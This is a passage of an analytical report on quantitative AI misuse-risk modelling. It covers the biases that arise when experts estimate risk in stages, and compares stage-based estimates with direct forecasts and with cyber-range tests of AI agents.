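The best-known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), varied the structure of a fault tree for the event "a car fails to start". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. One group of college students saw a tree with six named causes and a seventh category, "All Other Problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named causes, plus the "other" category. All the students were told that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility. They then estimated how many of every 100 delays each category caused.

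Students with the full tree put 7.8 per cent of delays under "other" and 39 per cent under starting, ignition and mischief, three causes that one of the shorter trees left out. Students with that shorter tree should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under "other", but they put only about 16 per cent there. They assigned most of the delays from the omitted causes to the three causes still listed, whose share rose from 53 per cent to about 84 per cent.

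A second study found the same effect, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

Experts are likely to underestimate the leak term, which stands for the routes that a risk model leaves out. Suppose the listed routes produce 53 successful attacks a year and unlisted ones produce 47. If experts look at the listed routes and put only 16 per cent of successes under "other", the analyst will estimate a total of about 63 attacks instead of 100. Asking experts for a leak is still better than setting it to zero, which would give 53.

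Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree had little effect, but that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. One explanation is that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. In five later studies, probability judgments leaned towards equal shares in this way. This bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it.

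For example, an expert might estimate what share of attackers takes each of three routes. Equal shares would be 33 per cent each. If the analyst splits the first route into two variants, equal shares become 25 per cent each, and the first route's total rises to 50 per cent. An analyst who uses the CHOICE gate, in which attackers take one route or another, should therefore check whether the shares result from how the routes were listed.

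### Support theory

*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Tversky and Koehler, suggests a general explanation for such effects: people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually judge the longer description more likely. Tversky and Koehler call this *unpacking*.

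In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways an attacker could succeed or fail at a stage can change the judged probability of success, even though the attacker's real chances stay the same. Suppose the support for "the attacker gets through this stage" is 2 and the support for "the attacker fails" is 8. The judged probability of success is its share of the total support, which is 0.2. If the question lists three ways to get through, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the support for success rises to 3 and the probability to 0.27. If the question instead lists several ways to fail, and this raises the support for failure to 12, the probability falls to 0.14.

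People might reasonably take the fact that an item is listed as a hint that it matters. To rule out this explanation, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit is unrelated to family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

The effect also appears among people with relevant practical experience. Researchers gave 32 men who had planned searches for missing people a fictional case and asked how likely it was that the person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave higher estimates than those who first considered the possibilities inside the area.

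A briefing can influence a stage estimate in the same way. If the organisers list five ways AI could help with a stage and mention defences only in general terms, the experts will probably estimate too much uplift. Murray and colleagues reduce this risk by asking experts to consider both the AI capabilities that help overcome a defence and the defences that would still work. Tversky and Koehler found that the distortion is smaller when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, which is another reason to ask how many of 1,000 attempts would succeed.

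The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. An analyst therefore can't assume that unpacking always raises estimates by a predictable factor and divide by that factor afterwards.

These experiments concern alternatives, any one of which is enough to cause the event. They apply directly to lists of routes, but only indirectly to a chain of stages in which an attacker must complete every one. The debate about long chains has mostly taken place outside psychology journals.

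### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver's article was called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", and an average probability of about 52 per cent per stage gives that figure. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the article as a clear case of a general error in which a forecaster lists several things that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a total that is far too low.

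Events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so one surprising result doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it does favour a forecast of 30 per cent by a factor of 15. Yudkowsky's argument rests more on how people choose the probabilities. By late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article about the argument, splits this into roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates, then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Forecasters who have learned that people are usually overconfident may hesitate to give a figure as high as 90 per cent. Yudkowsky argues that if they refuse to use such figures, they can drive the probability of anything towards zero by adding stages.

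An expert who never gives a stage a probability above 0.8 can't give a ten-stage pathway a probability above 0.11. If the true probability at each stage is 0.95, the pathway's true probability is 0.60.

The same reluctance would hide uplift. If AI raises the chance of success at each of ten stages from 0.75 to 0.95, the true uplift ratio is 10.6, but an expert who won't go above 0.8 would report 1.9. This error understates uplift, whereas the experts at the start of this section overstated it by seeing a little help at every stage. An analyst can't correct for a long chain with a standard adjustment, because the direction of the error depends on the experts' habits and on how hard the stages are.

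Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid because the chain rule is exact, although some people have concluded otherwise from the argument. The error is in the numbers people multiply.

A second reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends staged models as a way of thinking. It comes from someone who had used one to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Arbital warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. The forecaster replied that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided, before building the model, how high the probability must be for him to sign up. He also argued that going through the stages helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to assume a project will go as planned.

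Setting the threshold in advance protects against a forecaster who wants a particular answer, but it doesn't help an honest forecaster who is reluctant to use high probabilities. The planning argument is stronger for attack pathways, because someone who pictures a successful attack may overlook a difficult stage that a list would bring to mind.

A long list of alternatives can cause the opposite problem. Suppose an analyst lists ten routes, and an expert, unwilling to call any of them impossible, gives each a 5 per cent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 40 per cent. A model with many required stages and many alternative routes could therefore be wrong in either direction, and the analyst couldn't tell which from the total alone.

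### The case for dividing the pathway

The argument that stage estimates give a better total than one overall judgment has four premises:

1. Experts answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones.
2. Errors in the separate answers partly cancel.
3. The stages cover the routes that attackers would really take.
4. Each answer is conditional on success at the earlier stages.

SaferAI's modellers defended the use of narrow questions in the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. Experts at their workshops had told them that narrower questions were easier to reason about. The modellers also cited a textbook on elicitation, *Uncertain Judgments*, which refers to three studies, including Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), as evidence that narrower questions produce better estimates. They cautioned that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of modelling. Experts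 may also find a question easier without answering it more accurately. SaferAI published no scores for its experts on questions with known answers, so readers can't tell how accurate they are on narrow questions.

Suppose an expert's estimate for any stage is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product of five estimates is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If one direct estimate of the whole pathway would be off by a factor of 5, dividing the pathway gives a better answer, and this holds up to about 15 stages. If the direct estimate would be off by only a factor of 2, dividing the pathway into three or more stages makes the answer worse.

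Errors cancel less when they have a common cause, such as overestimating the attackers' general ability. If the errors at any two stages have a correlation of 0.5, the product of five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 4.8 and loses nearly all of its advantage over the poor direct estimate. If all five estimates are too high by a factor of 1.5, none of the error cancels and the product is 7.6 times too high.

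Dividing the pathway into stages helps most when nobody has a good sense of the overall answer and different stages have different kinds of evidence, such as a laboratory trial for one and incident records for another. It helps least when one expert estimates every stage from the same general impression of what AI can do.

The definition of a stage determines how many routes its estimate includes. For example, success at a stage might have a probability of 0.4 by one particular method and 0.6 by any method. If the remaining stages have a combined probability of 0.1, the pathway probability is 0.04 when the stage is defined as success by that one method and 0.06 when it is defined as success by any method.

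The definitions matter even more for judging safeguards. Suppose a safeguard cuts the method's probability from 0.4 to 0.1. In the narrow model, risk falls by 75 per cent. In the broad model, attackers can still use the other methods. If these are independent of the first, the stage probability falls only from 0.6 to 0.4, which cuts the risk by a third. A narrow model can therefore underestimate the total risk and make a safeguard look more effective than it is.

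Murray and colleagues found that experts needed very detailed scenarios to make credible estimates, and say this forced the study to sacrifice breadth for depth. Each added detail makes the question clearer but excludes some attacks. An expert who knows the exact target, method and type of attacker may therefore give a good estimate that covers only a small part of the risk.

**Conditional answers.** Multiplying general success rates instead of conditional ones causes the error described in the previous section, and the error grows quickly with the number of stages. For the two groups of attackers in that section's example, the result is 2.8 times too low with two stages, almost 13 times too low with three and more than 300 times too low with five. The more stages an organiser adds, the more important it is that the experts remember the condition.

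None of the four premises holds for every pathway. The best number of stages depends on the available evidence, so it may make sense to divide one part of a pathway into many stages and ask a single broad question about another part.

### Attackers who change route

Even a complete list of routes can go out of date as soon as somebody acts on it. Jackson and colleagues point out that most risk models are snapshots of one likely pathway against an assumed set of defences. Attackers and defenders respond to each other during an attack that lasts days or weeks, and both sides change their methods from month to month.

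Suppose 70 per cent of attackers take route A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the rest take route B, which succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The overall chance of success is 27 per cent. A new safeguard then cuts the success rate on route A to 10 per cent. A model that assumes the shares stay fixed predicts that the overall chance will fall to 13 per cent. If every attacker moves to route B, it falls only to 20 per cent, which is half the predicted reduction.

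The switch also means that a defender would learn most by studying the stages of route B instead of those of route A. An analyst may have left out the route B stages because few attackers used that route before the safeguard.

Jackson and colleagues list several ways to represent such responses, including variables that change over time, formulas for how defenders react, and *agent-based models*, which simulate attackers and defenders as separate decision-makers. These methods require many more uncertain numbers. In the two-route example, the analyst would need to know how many attackers notice that route A has become harder, how many can use route B, and how quickly they switch. The analyst could instead keep the model simple and replace it often, but workshop participants worried that the people who build risk models and test AI systems have too few resources to keep up.

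An analyst without data on switching can still calculate the range of its possible effects. In the example, the pathway probability after the safeguard is 0.13 if nobody switches and 0.20 if everyone does. If the decision would be the same at both ends of that range, the analyst doesn't need to estimate how many would switch.

### Asking about annual risk directly

An organiser could avoid the problems of choosing stages by asking experts for the final figure directly. A critic argued for this in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. The critic would describe the actual AI model in full and ask for the median annual risk, instead of asking how likely a certain attacker is to pass a certain stage with an AI that can solve certain puzzles. Experts could explain their reasoning and even build rough models of their own, but the organiser wouldn't derive the total from a fixed structure.

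The critic's main reason was that a fixed structure can leave out factors that change the answer more than any stage estimate does. Very profitable attacks, for example, would attract many more attempts. Defenders who were losing money would invest in protection, attackers would run out of easy targets, and companies or governments might step in if losses rose sharply. AI could also help defenders find flaws in their own software. An expert asked to estimate the total can take all of these into account.

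SaferAI's modellers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they are static, but they doubted that asking experts directly would do better, since each expert would have to work out the whole chain of events in their head. They also said that a single total can't show where the risk comes from, and their models are partly meant to help people choose safeguards and tests.

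They had also argued that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. The critic called this a bad reason. Suppose two experts agree on every stage probability, but one expects the number of attacks to triple and the other expects better defences to halve it. Their totals differ by a factor of six. If the model leaves out both effects, the experts will appear to agree closely, even though they would have disagreed if asked about the total.

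The modellers replied that experts can also disagree about a total because they read the question differently, and that narrow questions reduce these differences. They conceded that an organiser might want experts to use their own interpretations, since the average would then cover more possibilities. They admitted that they had no good counterargument and hadn't tested the idea.

How much each stage appears to contribute to the risk also depends on how the analyst divides the pathway. In the four-stage example from the first section, the uplift ratios are 1.2, 2, 1.25 and 1.1, and stage 1 accounts for 15 per cent of the increase, measured in logarithms. If the analyst splits stage 1 in two and experts again estimate a ratio of 1.2 for each half, its share rises to 26 per cent and it overtakes stage 3. A defender who follows the ranking would then spend money on a different stage.

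Neither side had data to settle the dispute. The modellers wanted to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to find unrealistic parts of the staged model, but said they had lacked the time and the money to pay enough cybersecurity experts. The two approaches also suit partly different questions. The critic's objection is serious when deciding about total risk, because effects left out of the staged model can make up most of the total. But a direct estimate of the total is of little use for choosing between safeguards without at least a rough account of the stages.

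### Estimating with more than one set of stages

An analyst can measure how much the division matters by estimating the same pathway twice with different stages. The procedure has five parts:

1. Fix the attacker, target, time period, baseline and type of AI help, so that only the stages differ.
2. Write at least two decompositions, such as one with four stages and one with eight, and include a question about unlisted routes in each.
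3. Assign experts to the decompositions at random. If the same experts did both, they could adjust their second set of answers to match the first.
4. Compare the totals, the uplift ratios and the ranking of the stages.
5. Publish the result for each decomposition as well as any average.

The ranking is easier to compare if the two versions of the pathway share some stage boundaries. In the hypothetical results below, one panel estimated four stages, and another estimated eight, made by splitting each of the four in two. Both panels estimated a pathway probability of 0.02 without AI.

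| Part of the pathway | Uplift ratio from the four-stage panel | Uplift ratio from the eight-stage panel |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 1.2 | 1.31 |
| Part 2 | 2 | 1.95 |
| Part 3 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| Part 4 | 1.1 | 1.39 |
| Whole pathway | 3.3 | 5.4 |

Both panels rank part 2 first and part 3 second, so a defender can choose part 2 with some confidence. But they disagree about the total, so a regulator with a threshold at a ratio of 4 would reach a different decision depending on which panel's estimate they used. An average of about 4.2 would hide this. Most of the gap comes from parts 3 and 4, so the organisers could ask both panels to compare their reasons for those parts. The eight-stage panel may have thought of a kind of help that the other panel missed, or it may have credited AI with a little help on every question.

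Some of the gap may also be chance. If individual experts' ratios typically lie a factor of 1.65 above or below their panel's average, a study would need about 17 experts per panel to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 3.3 and 5.4. SaferAI found nine willing experts after approaching 43, so few organisers could run the full test for every scenario. They could first try the alternative decompositions on experts simulated by language models, and save human panels for pathways where the totals differ. Language models may be more or less sensitive than people to how a pathway is divided, so a small gap between simulated panels wouldn't rule out a large one between human panels.

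No published AI study appears to have run this test on a single pathway, although existing decompositions differ greatly in size. SaferAI's cyber models have up to 14 stages. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative by Wisakanto and colleagues with only three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. That method sorts results into bands that span orders of magnitude, so a comparison with SaferAI's figures would reveal only large differences.

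The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues supports the idea behind the test. Participants doubted that scarce data can support fine detail, so they favoured combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. The paper's research priorities include criteria for choosing the level of detail and methods for combining several models.

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models of the same risk. If models with different structures give similar results, confidence in those results should rise, and if they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues also say that agreement on how interventions rank may be more useful for decisions than accurate totals. But two decompositions by the same team may agree only because they share a baseline that is too low or omit the same route.

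The paper also suggests averaging the models with a technique from weather forecasting that gives more weight to models with a better record. Models of catastrophic attacks have no such record, because the attacks haven't happened. An analyst could weight the models equally, but then the average would depend on how many versions of each kind they included. Publishing the separate totals avoids that problem.

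The people who choose the stages may have an interest in the result. A company that wants to show a low absolute risk benefits from a long chain if experts avoid high probabilities, while one that wants to show a low uplift ratio benefits from a short chain if experts estimate a little help at every stage. Jackson and colleagues think that thresholds registered in advance will probably need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does. If a company had to register its decompositions with the threshold, before any expert gave an estimate, it could not try several and report only the most convenient.

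## Checking stage-by-stage estimates against whole-outcome forecasts and tests

Estimating a pathway twice with different stages can show that the total depends on how the analyst divided it, but both totals still come from multiplying estimates. Analysts can also check the result without using stages, by asking forecasters for the chance of the final harm, letting an AI agent attempt a whole simulated attack, or comparing a model's predictions with recorded incidents.

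### Forecasting the final harm

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it calls the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent.

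The respondents then repeated the forecast under thirteen hypothetical conditions. One was that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Under that condition the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, and the generalists gave similar answers.

FRI tested safeguards in the same way. When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent. They then also assumed that AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaking, and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. This is the combined effect of all the measures, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

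Each question specified one capability and asked about the final outcome, so respondents had to judge for themselves how many people would try to cause an epidemic, whether those people could do the rest of the work, and how well defenders would respond. Two experts could both answer 1.5 per cent even if one expected many weak attempts and the other a few strong ones.

A forecast of this kind also differs from a stage uplift, because someone who learns that AI has matched the virologists will probably conclude that it has become good at other things too. Suppose the tested skill alone would double the risk, and AI systems that have it usually have another skill that doubles the risk again. A forecaster would correctly report a fourfold increase, while an analyst who changed only the tested stage would correctly report a twofold one. This may be why the median estimate was slightly higher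 given the test score (1.5 per cent) than given the assumption that half of non-experts could do the laboratory work (1.25 per cent), although the difference could also be noise.

The fivefold increase is a ratio of two medians, so it may not match the increase a typical expert expects. Suppose three experts give baseline estimates of 0.1, 0.3 and 3 per cent, and with-AI estimates of 1.5, 0.4 and 3.3 per cent. The medians are 0.3 and 1.5, a ratio of 5, but the experts' own ratios are 15, 1.3 and 1.1. To check a stage model's uplift ratio, an analyst needs the individual ratios.

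Most respondents forecast that AI would match the virologists only after 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' error of several years about when AI would reach this capability is little evidence about whether 1.5 per cent is the right estimate of the risk once it has.

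### From a trial result to an annual risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from a trial result and works out the annual risk that it implies. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit organisation GovAI, considers only epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. The model has six parameters:

1. the number of people of each type (biology specialists with doctorates, science graduates, and others)
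2. the share of each type who could do the technical work
3. the share whom other obstacles would stop
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti uses a hypothetical trial result to change the second parameter. In this scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza from 1 to 11 per cent. The scenario also assumes that AI helps people write attack plans that an expert panel finds satisfactory. The estimated chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to about 1.0 per cent a year.

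In this scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly rate of attempts doubles among graduates and others. The risk rises only sevenfold, not the 22-fold that multiplying the two increases would give, because most of the newly capable people come from groups that, in the model, are far less likely than the specialists to try. Righetti's three types of people serve the same purpose as the parent node described earlier, which is to keep track of who becomes capable.

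The result depends heavily on how the analyst applies the trial's gain to the population. Suppose 5 per cent of a trial's volunteers succeed without AI and 15 per cent with it. Adding the 10-percentage-point gain to a population baseline of 1 per cent gives 11 per cent, but applying the trial's odds ratio gives 3.3 per cent. Adding the points is right if the volunteers represent graduates in general. If the volunteers are unusually able or motivated, as their higher success rate without AI would suggest, adding the points probably overstates the gain.

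Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. The web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents these two figures as Righetti's result, along with about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion in damages a year. The report itself gives Righetti's increase as 12,000 deaths or about $100 billion. The implied value of a death is therefore about $12 million on the web page and $8 million in the report, so the web page probably summarises a different version of the calculation. It is unclear which version is newer, but the report prints the parameters behind its figures, so readers can check them.

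| | Event | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts, direct forecast | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| Righetti's staged model | Epidemic caused by an individual or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |

FRI's probability is higher than Righetti's, as it should be, because FRI's wording also covers states, larger groups and accidents. A staged model that gave a baseline of 2 per cent for lone attackers would have contradicted FRI's direct forecast.

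However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. FRI helped run Righetti's survey, and responding to Righetti's model may have pulled the reviewers' answers towards it. The staged estimates are also so uncertain that a direct forecast could hardly contradict them: Righetti's 90 per cent range with AI runs from 0.15 to almost 13 per cent a year.

A decision can still depend on differences within that range. Righetti notes that $100 billion in damages would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths a year. At the same value per death, that is about $50 billion in damages, half the amount Righetti cites.

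### Computer worms, estimated both ways

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports a staged and a direct estimate from the same survey. The study concerns worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer) that destroy or lock data. The staged model multiplies the number of attackers capable of launching a worm, their willingness to do so, and the damage that would follow. Respondents also estimated the overall probability and cost of such attacks directly, because the researchers wanted a figure that didn't depend on the model's structure.

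Both estimates compared a scenario with no further AI progress to one with a specific advance. In the second scenario, respondents assumed a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build a rare and powerful type of attack tool within three months. They also assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

In the staged model, this advance raised the expected yearly damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. In the direct estimates, the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and the total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The direct figure is larger partly because it includes every attack in the year, while the staged figure includes only the first. Both methods put the added risk in the billions, but a closer comparison would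 require them to measure the same thing.

The experts and forecasters agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk but disagreed substantially about parts of the model, such as how willing states would be to launch such an attack. Agreement on the total therefore doesn't show that the estimates for each part are right. Suppose one respondent expects twice as many capable attackers as another but thinks each is half as likely to act. Their totals match, but they should expect different results from a safeguard that stops only some attackers.

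The respondents' estimates can also be checked against past damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two big worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion, which averages about $1.2 billion a year over 2017 to 2025. If "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, a two- to fivefold rise implies that the respondents' baseline was at least $4 billion a year. The respondents could still be right, because Halstead and Righetti think that a worst-case version of either attack could have cost around $100 billion. A 3 per cent yearly chance of one such attack would add $3 billion a year to the expected damage, but a nine-year record would usually contain no such attack.

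Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, given the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

### Testing the whole attack

For cyberattacks, researchers can also let an AI agent attempt the whole sequence in a *cyber range*, a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

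AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version had finished in six of ten by May, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. Anterola and colleagues, however, cite two in ten for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's own document. Ten runs are too few for such differences to mean much, since a model that finishes three could have a true completion rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

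If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, three completions in ten would imply a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. Six in ten would imply about 98.4 per cent. Under these assumptions, the newer version needed to improve by only about two percentage points per step to double its completion rate.

AISI's published averages allow a test of that assumption. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten runs in April. Three of those were full runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

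| | If steps were equal and independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, average steps in all runs | 18 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, average steps in failed runs | 12 | about 18 |
| Opus 4.6, full completions in ten runs, given its average of 16 steps | about 2 | 0 |

The failed runs got further than expected if every step were equally hard, and Opus 4.6 finished less often than its average would suggest. Both results fit a chain in which most steps are easy for the model and runs tend to stop at a few hard ones. The samples are too small to prove this. With seven failed runs, the gap between 12 and 18 could be chance, and Opus 4.6 would finish none of its ten runs about 9 per cent of the time even if all steps were equally hard.

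AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the same stalling in the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. The paper cautions that a record of where runs stop doesn't explain why. The agent may lack the skill for that step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan.

How difficulty is spread across steps matters when using the range to set stage probabilities. If 30 steps succeed 99.5 per cent of the time and two succeed 59 per cent of the time, the completion rate is again 0.3. Raising the two hard steps to 80 per cent lifts it to 0.55, but making all 30 easy steps perfect lifts it only to 0.35. In the equal-steps model, making any two steps perfect would lift it only to 0.32. An analyst who used 96 per cent throughout would therefore miss the steps where a better model, or a defender,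 could change the outcome most.

### Parts against wholes

Tests of separate skills can greatly overstate how well a model would do on a whole pathway. AISI reported in May that the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest self-contained tasks on every attempt, yet finished the range only six times in ten. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI security, is based on the same observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. An analyst who multiplied the scores from separate tasks would miss these failures.

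In the only comparison available, expert estimates erred in the other direction and were too low. Anterola and colleagues calculated a 0.084 chance of completion from SaferAI's stage estimates, but six of ten attempts were completed. If the true chance were 0.084, six or more completions would occur in only about one of every 18,000 sets of ten attempts, so the two numbers almost certainly don't describe the same quantity.

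The range results probably don't contradict SaferAI's estimates. SaferAI's experts were judging a criminal group that uses AI against a real company, but in the range the AI acts alone, faces no defenders, and starts inside the network. A fair comparison would therefore leave out the stages before access. If those stages had a combined probability of 0.3, the remaining stages would have a combined probability of 0.28, and ten runs are too few to distinguish that from six completions with much confidence. Anterola and colleagues also point out that the range's hardest phases aren't the ones where SaferAI found the most uplift. When they varied the estimates for the two hardest phases, the product of all the stages moved only between 0.05 and 0.12.

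A completion rate also depends on how much computation the tester pays for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, reports that performance kept improving as models used more computation, with no sign of levelling off. An expert who estimates a stage probability without knowing the attacker's computing budget leaves out a factor that affected results in these tests.

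AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its newest range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

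An attacker can also skip a stage, as happened in the range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that a configuration error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. A stage model of this network would have treated breaking into the outer systems as a required stage. The error made the test easier than AISI intended, but real networks contain errors too, and the leak term is meant to account for them.

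AISI turned off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI team responded to the attack, and the network was small, with no real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two organisations built different targets and may mean different things by "hardened".

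Even a perfect range would measure only one factor in the risk equation, the chance that an attempt succeeds. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so its result isn't an uplift estimate.

### What would count against a stage model

SaferAI's December 2025 estimates for an AI that saturates both of its benchmarks should be among the easiest to test. Models have since saturated Cybench, but Anterola and colleagues list the other benchmark, BountyBench, as far from saturated, based on a 2025 result in which AI agents solved at most 5 of 47 tasks at the first attempt. No one can say the predictions have failed until someone establishes whether the 2026 models saturate both benchmarks.

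Incident records mostly cover successful attacks, so they can be used to estimate the product of attempts and success rate, but not each factor separately. If a model predicts 1,000 attempts with a 10 per cent success rate, and attackers actually make 2,000 with a 5 per cent rate, the records will show the predicted 100 victims. The model would pass the test even though its estimate of attempts was half the true number and its estimated success rate was double the true rate.

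When access to an AI is restricted, it is hard to tell whether a prediction about its effects has failed. Suppose a model predicts that losses will triple if every attacker has full use of a new AI. If only a tenth of attackers do, losses rise by a factor of 1.2. Reported losses can easily change that much from year to year for other reasons, so neither flat losses nor a small rise would show whether the prediction was right. A useful test therefore requires measuring access and deciding beforehand which result would count as a failure.

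Jackson and colleagues describe the same obstacles in their September 2026 workshop paper. Sources differ widely in the harm they report, which makes it hard to test a model against past years. Incident databases typically don't record whether attackers used AI. As AI spreads, attacks without it will become harder to find, leaving less evidence for a baseline. They conclude that AI risk modelling lacks the check against outcomes that is standard in fields such as flood insurance.

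Waiting for outcomes is not a practical way to check forecasts of catastrophic biological attacks. If the annual risk of an epidemic caused by such an attack is 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 per cent. If the risk is 1.5 per cent, the chance is 86 per cent. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13, and thirty years by a factor of 1.4.

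Workshop participants therefore proposed checking parts of a model. Researchers could compare its estimates with the results of randomised trials before using those results to update it, because a trial can't test an estimate that is already based on it. The laboratory trial described earlier unintentionally provided such a check, and far fewer people finished the core tasks than forecasters had expected. That result is evidence against the forecasters' expectations for those tasks, but it doesn't test the rest of the pathway.

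The participants also suggested checking how a model's results change with its inputs. If the total barely moves when the analyst varies a parameter, an error in that parameter matters less. If the Shapley ranking of the factors stays the same with different sets of expert answers, the model is at least coherent. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. For example, the ranking will be stable if every expert overrates the same stage.

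Another proposal is to keep a running list of each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the modellers are in it. Modellers could then see which estimates to revise when new information arrives. Participants generally preferred updating after events, such as the arrival of a much stronger AI model or a new kind of attack, to updating only on fixed dates. AISI's December result is such an event. Engadget reports that the NCSC responded by advising organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated. SaferAI's published estimates date from December 2025.
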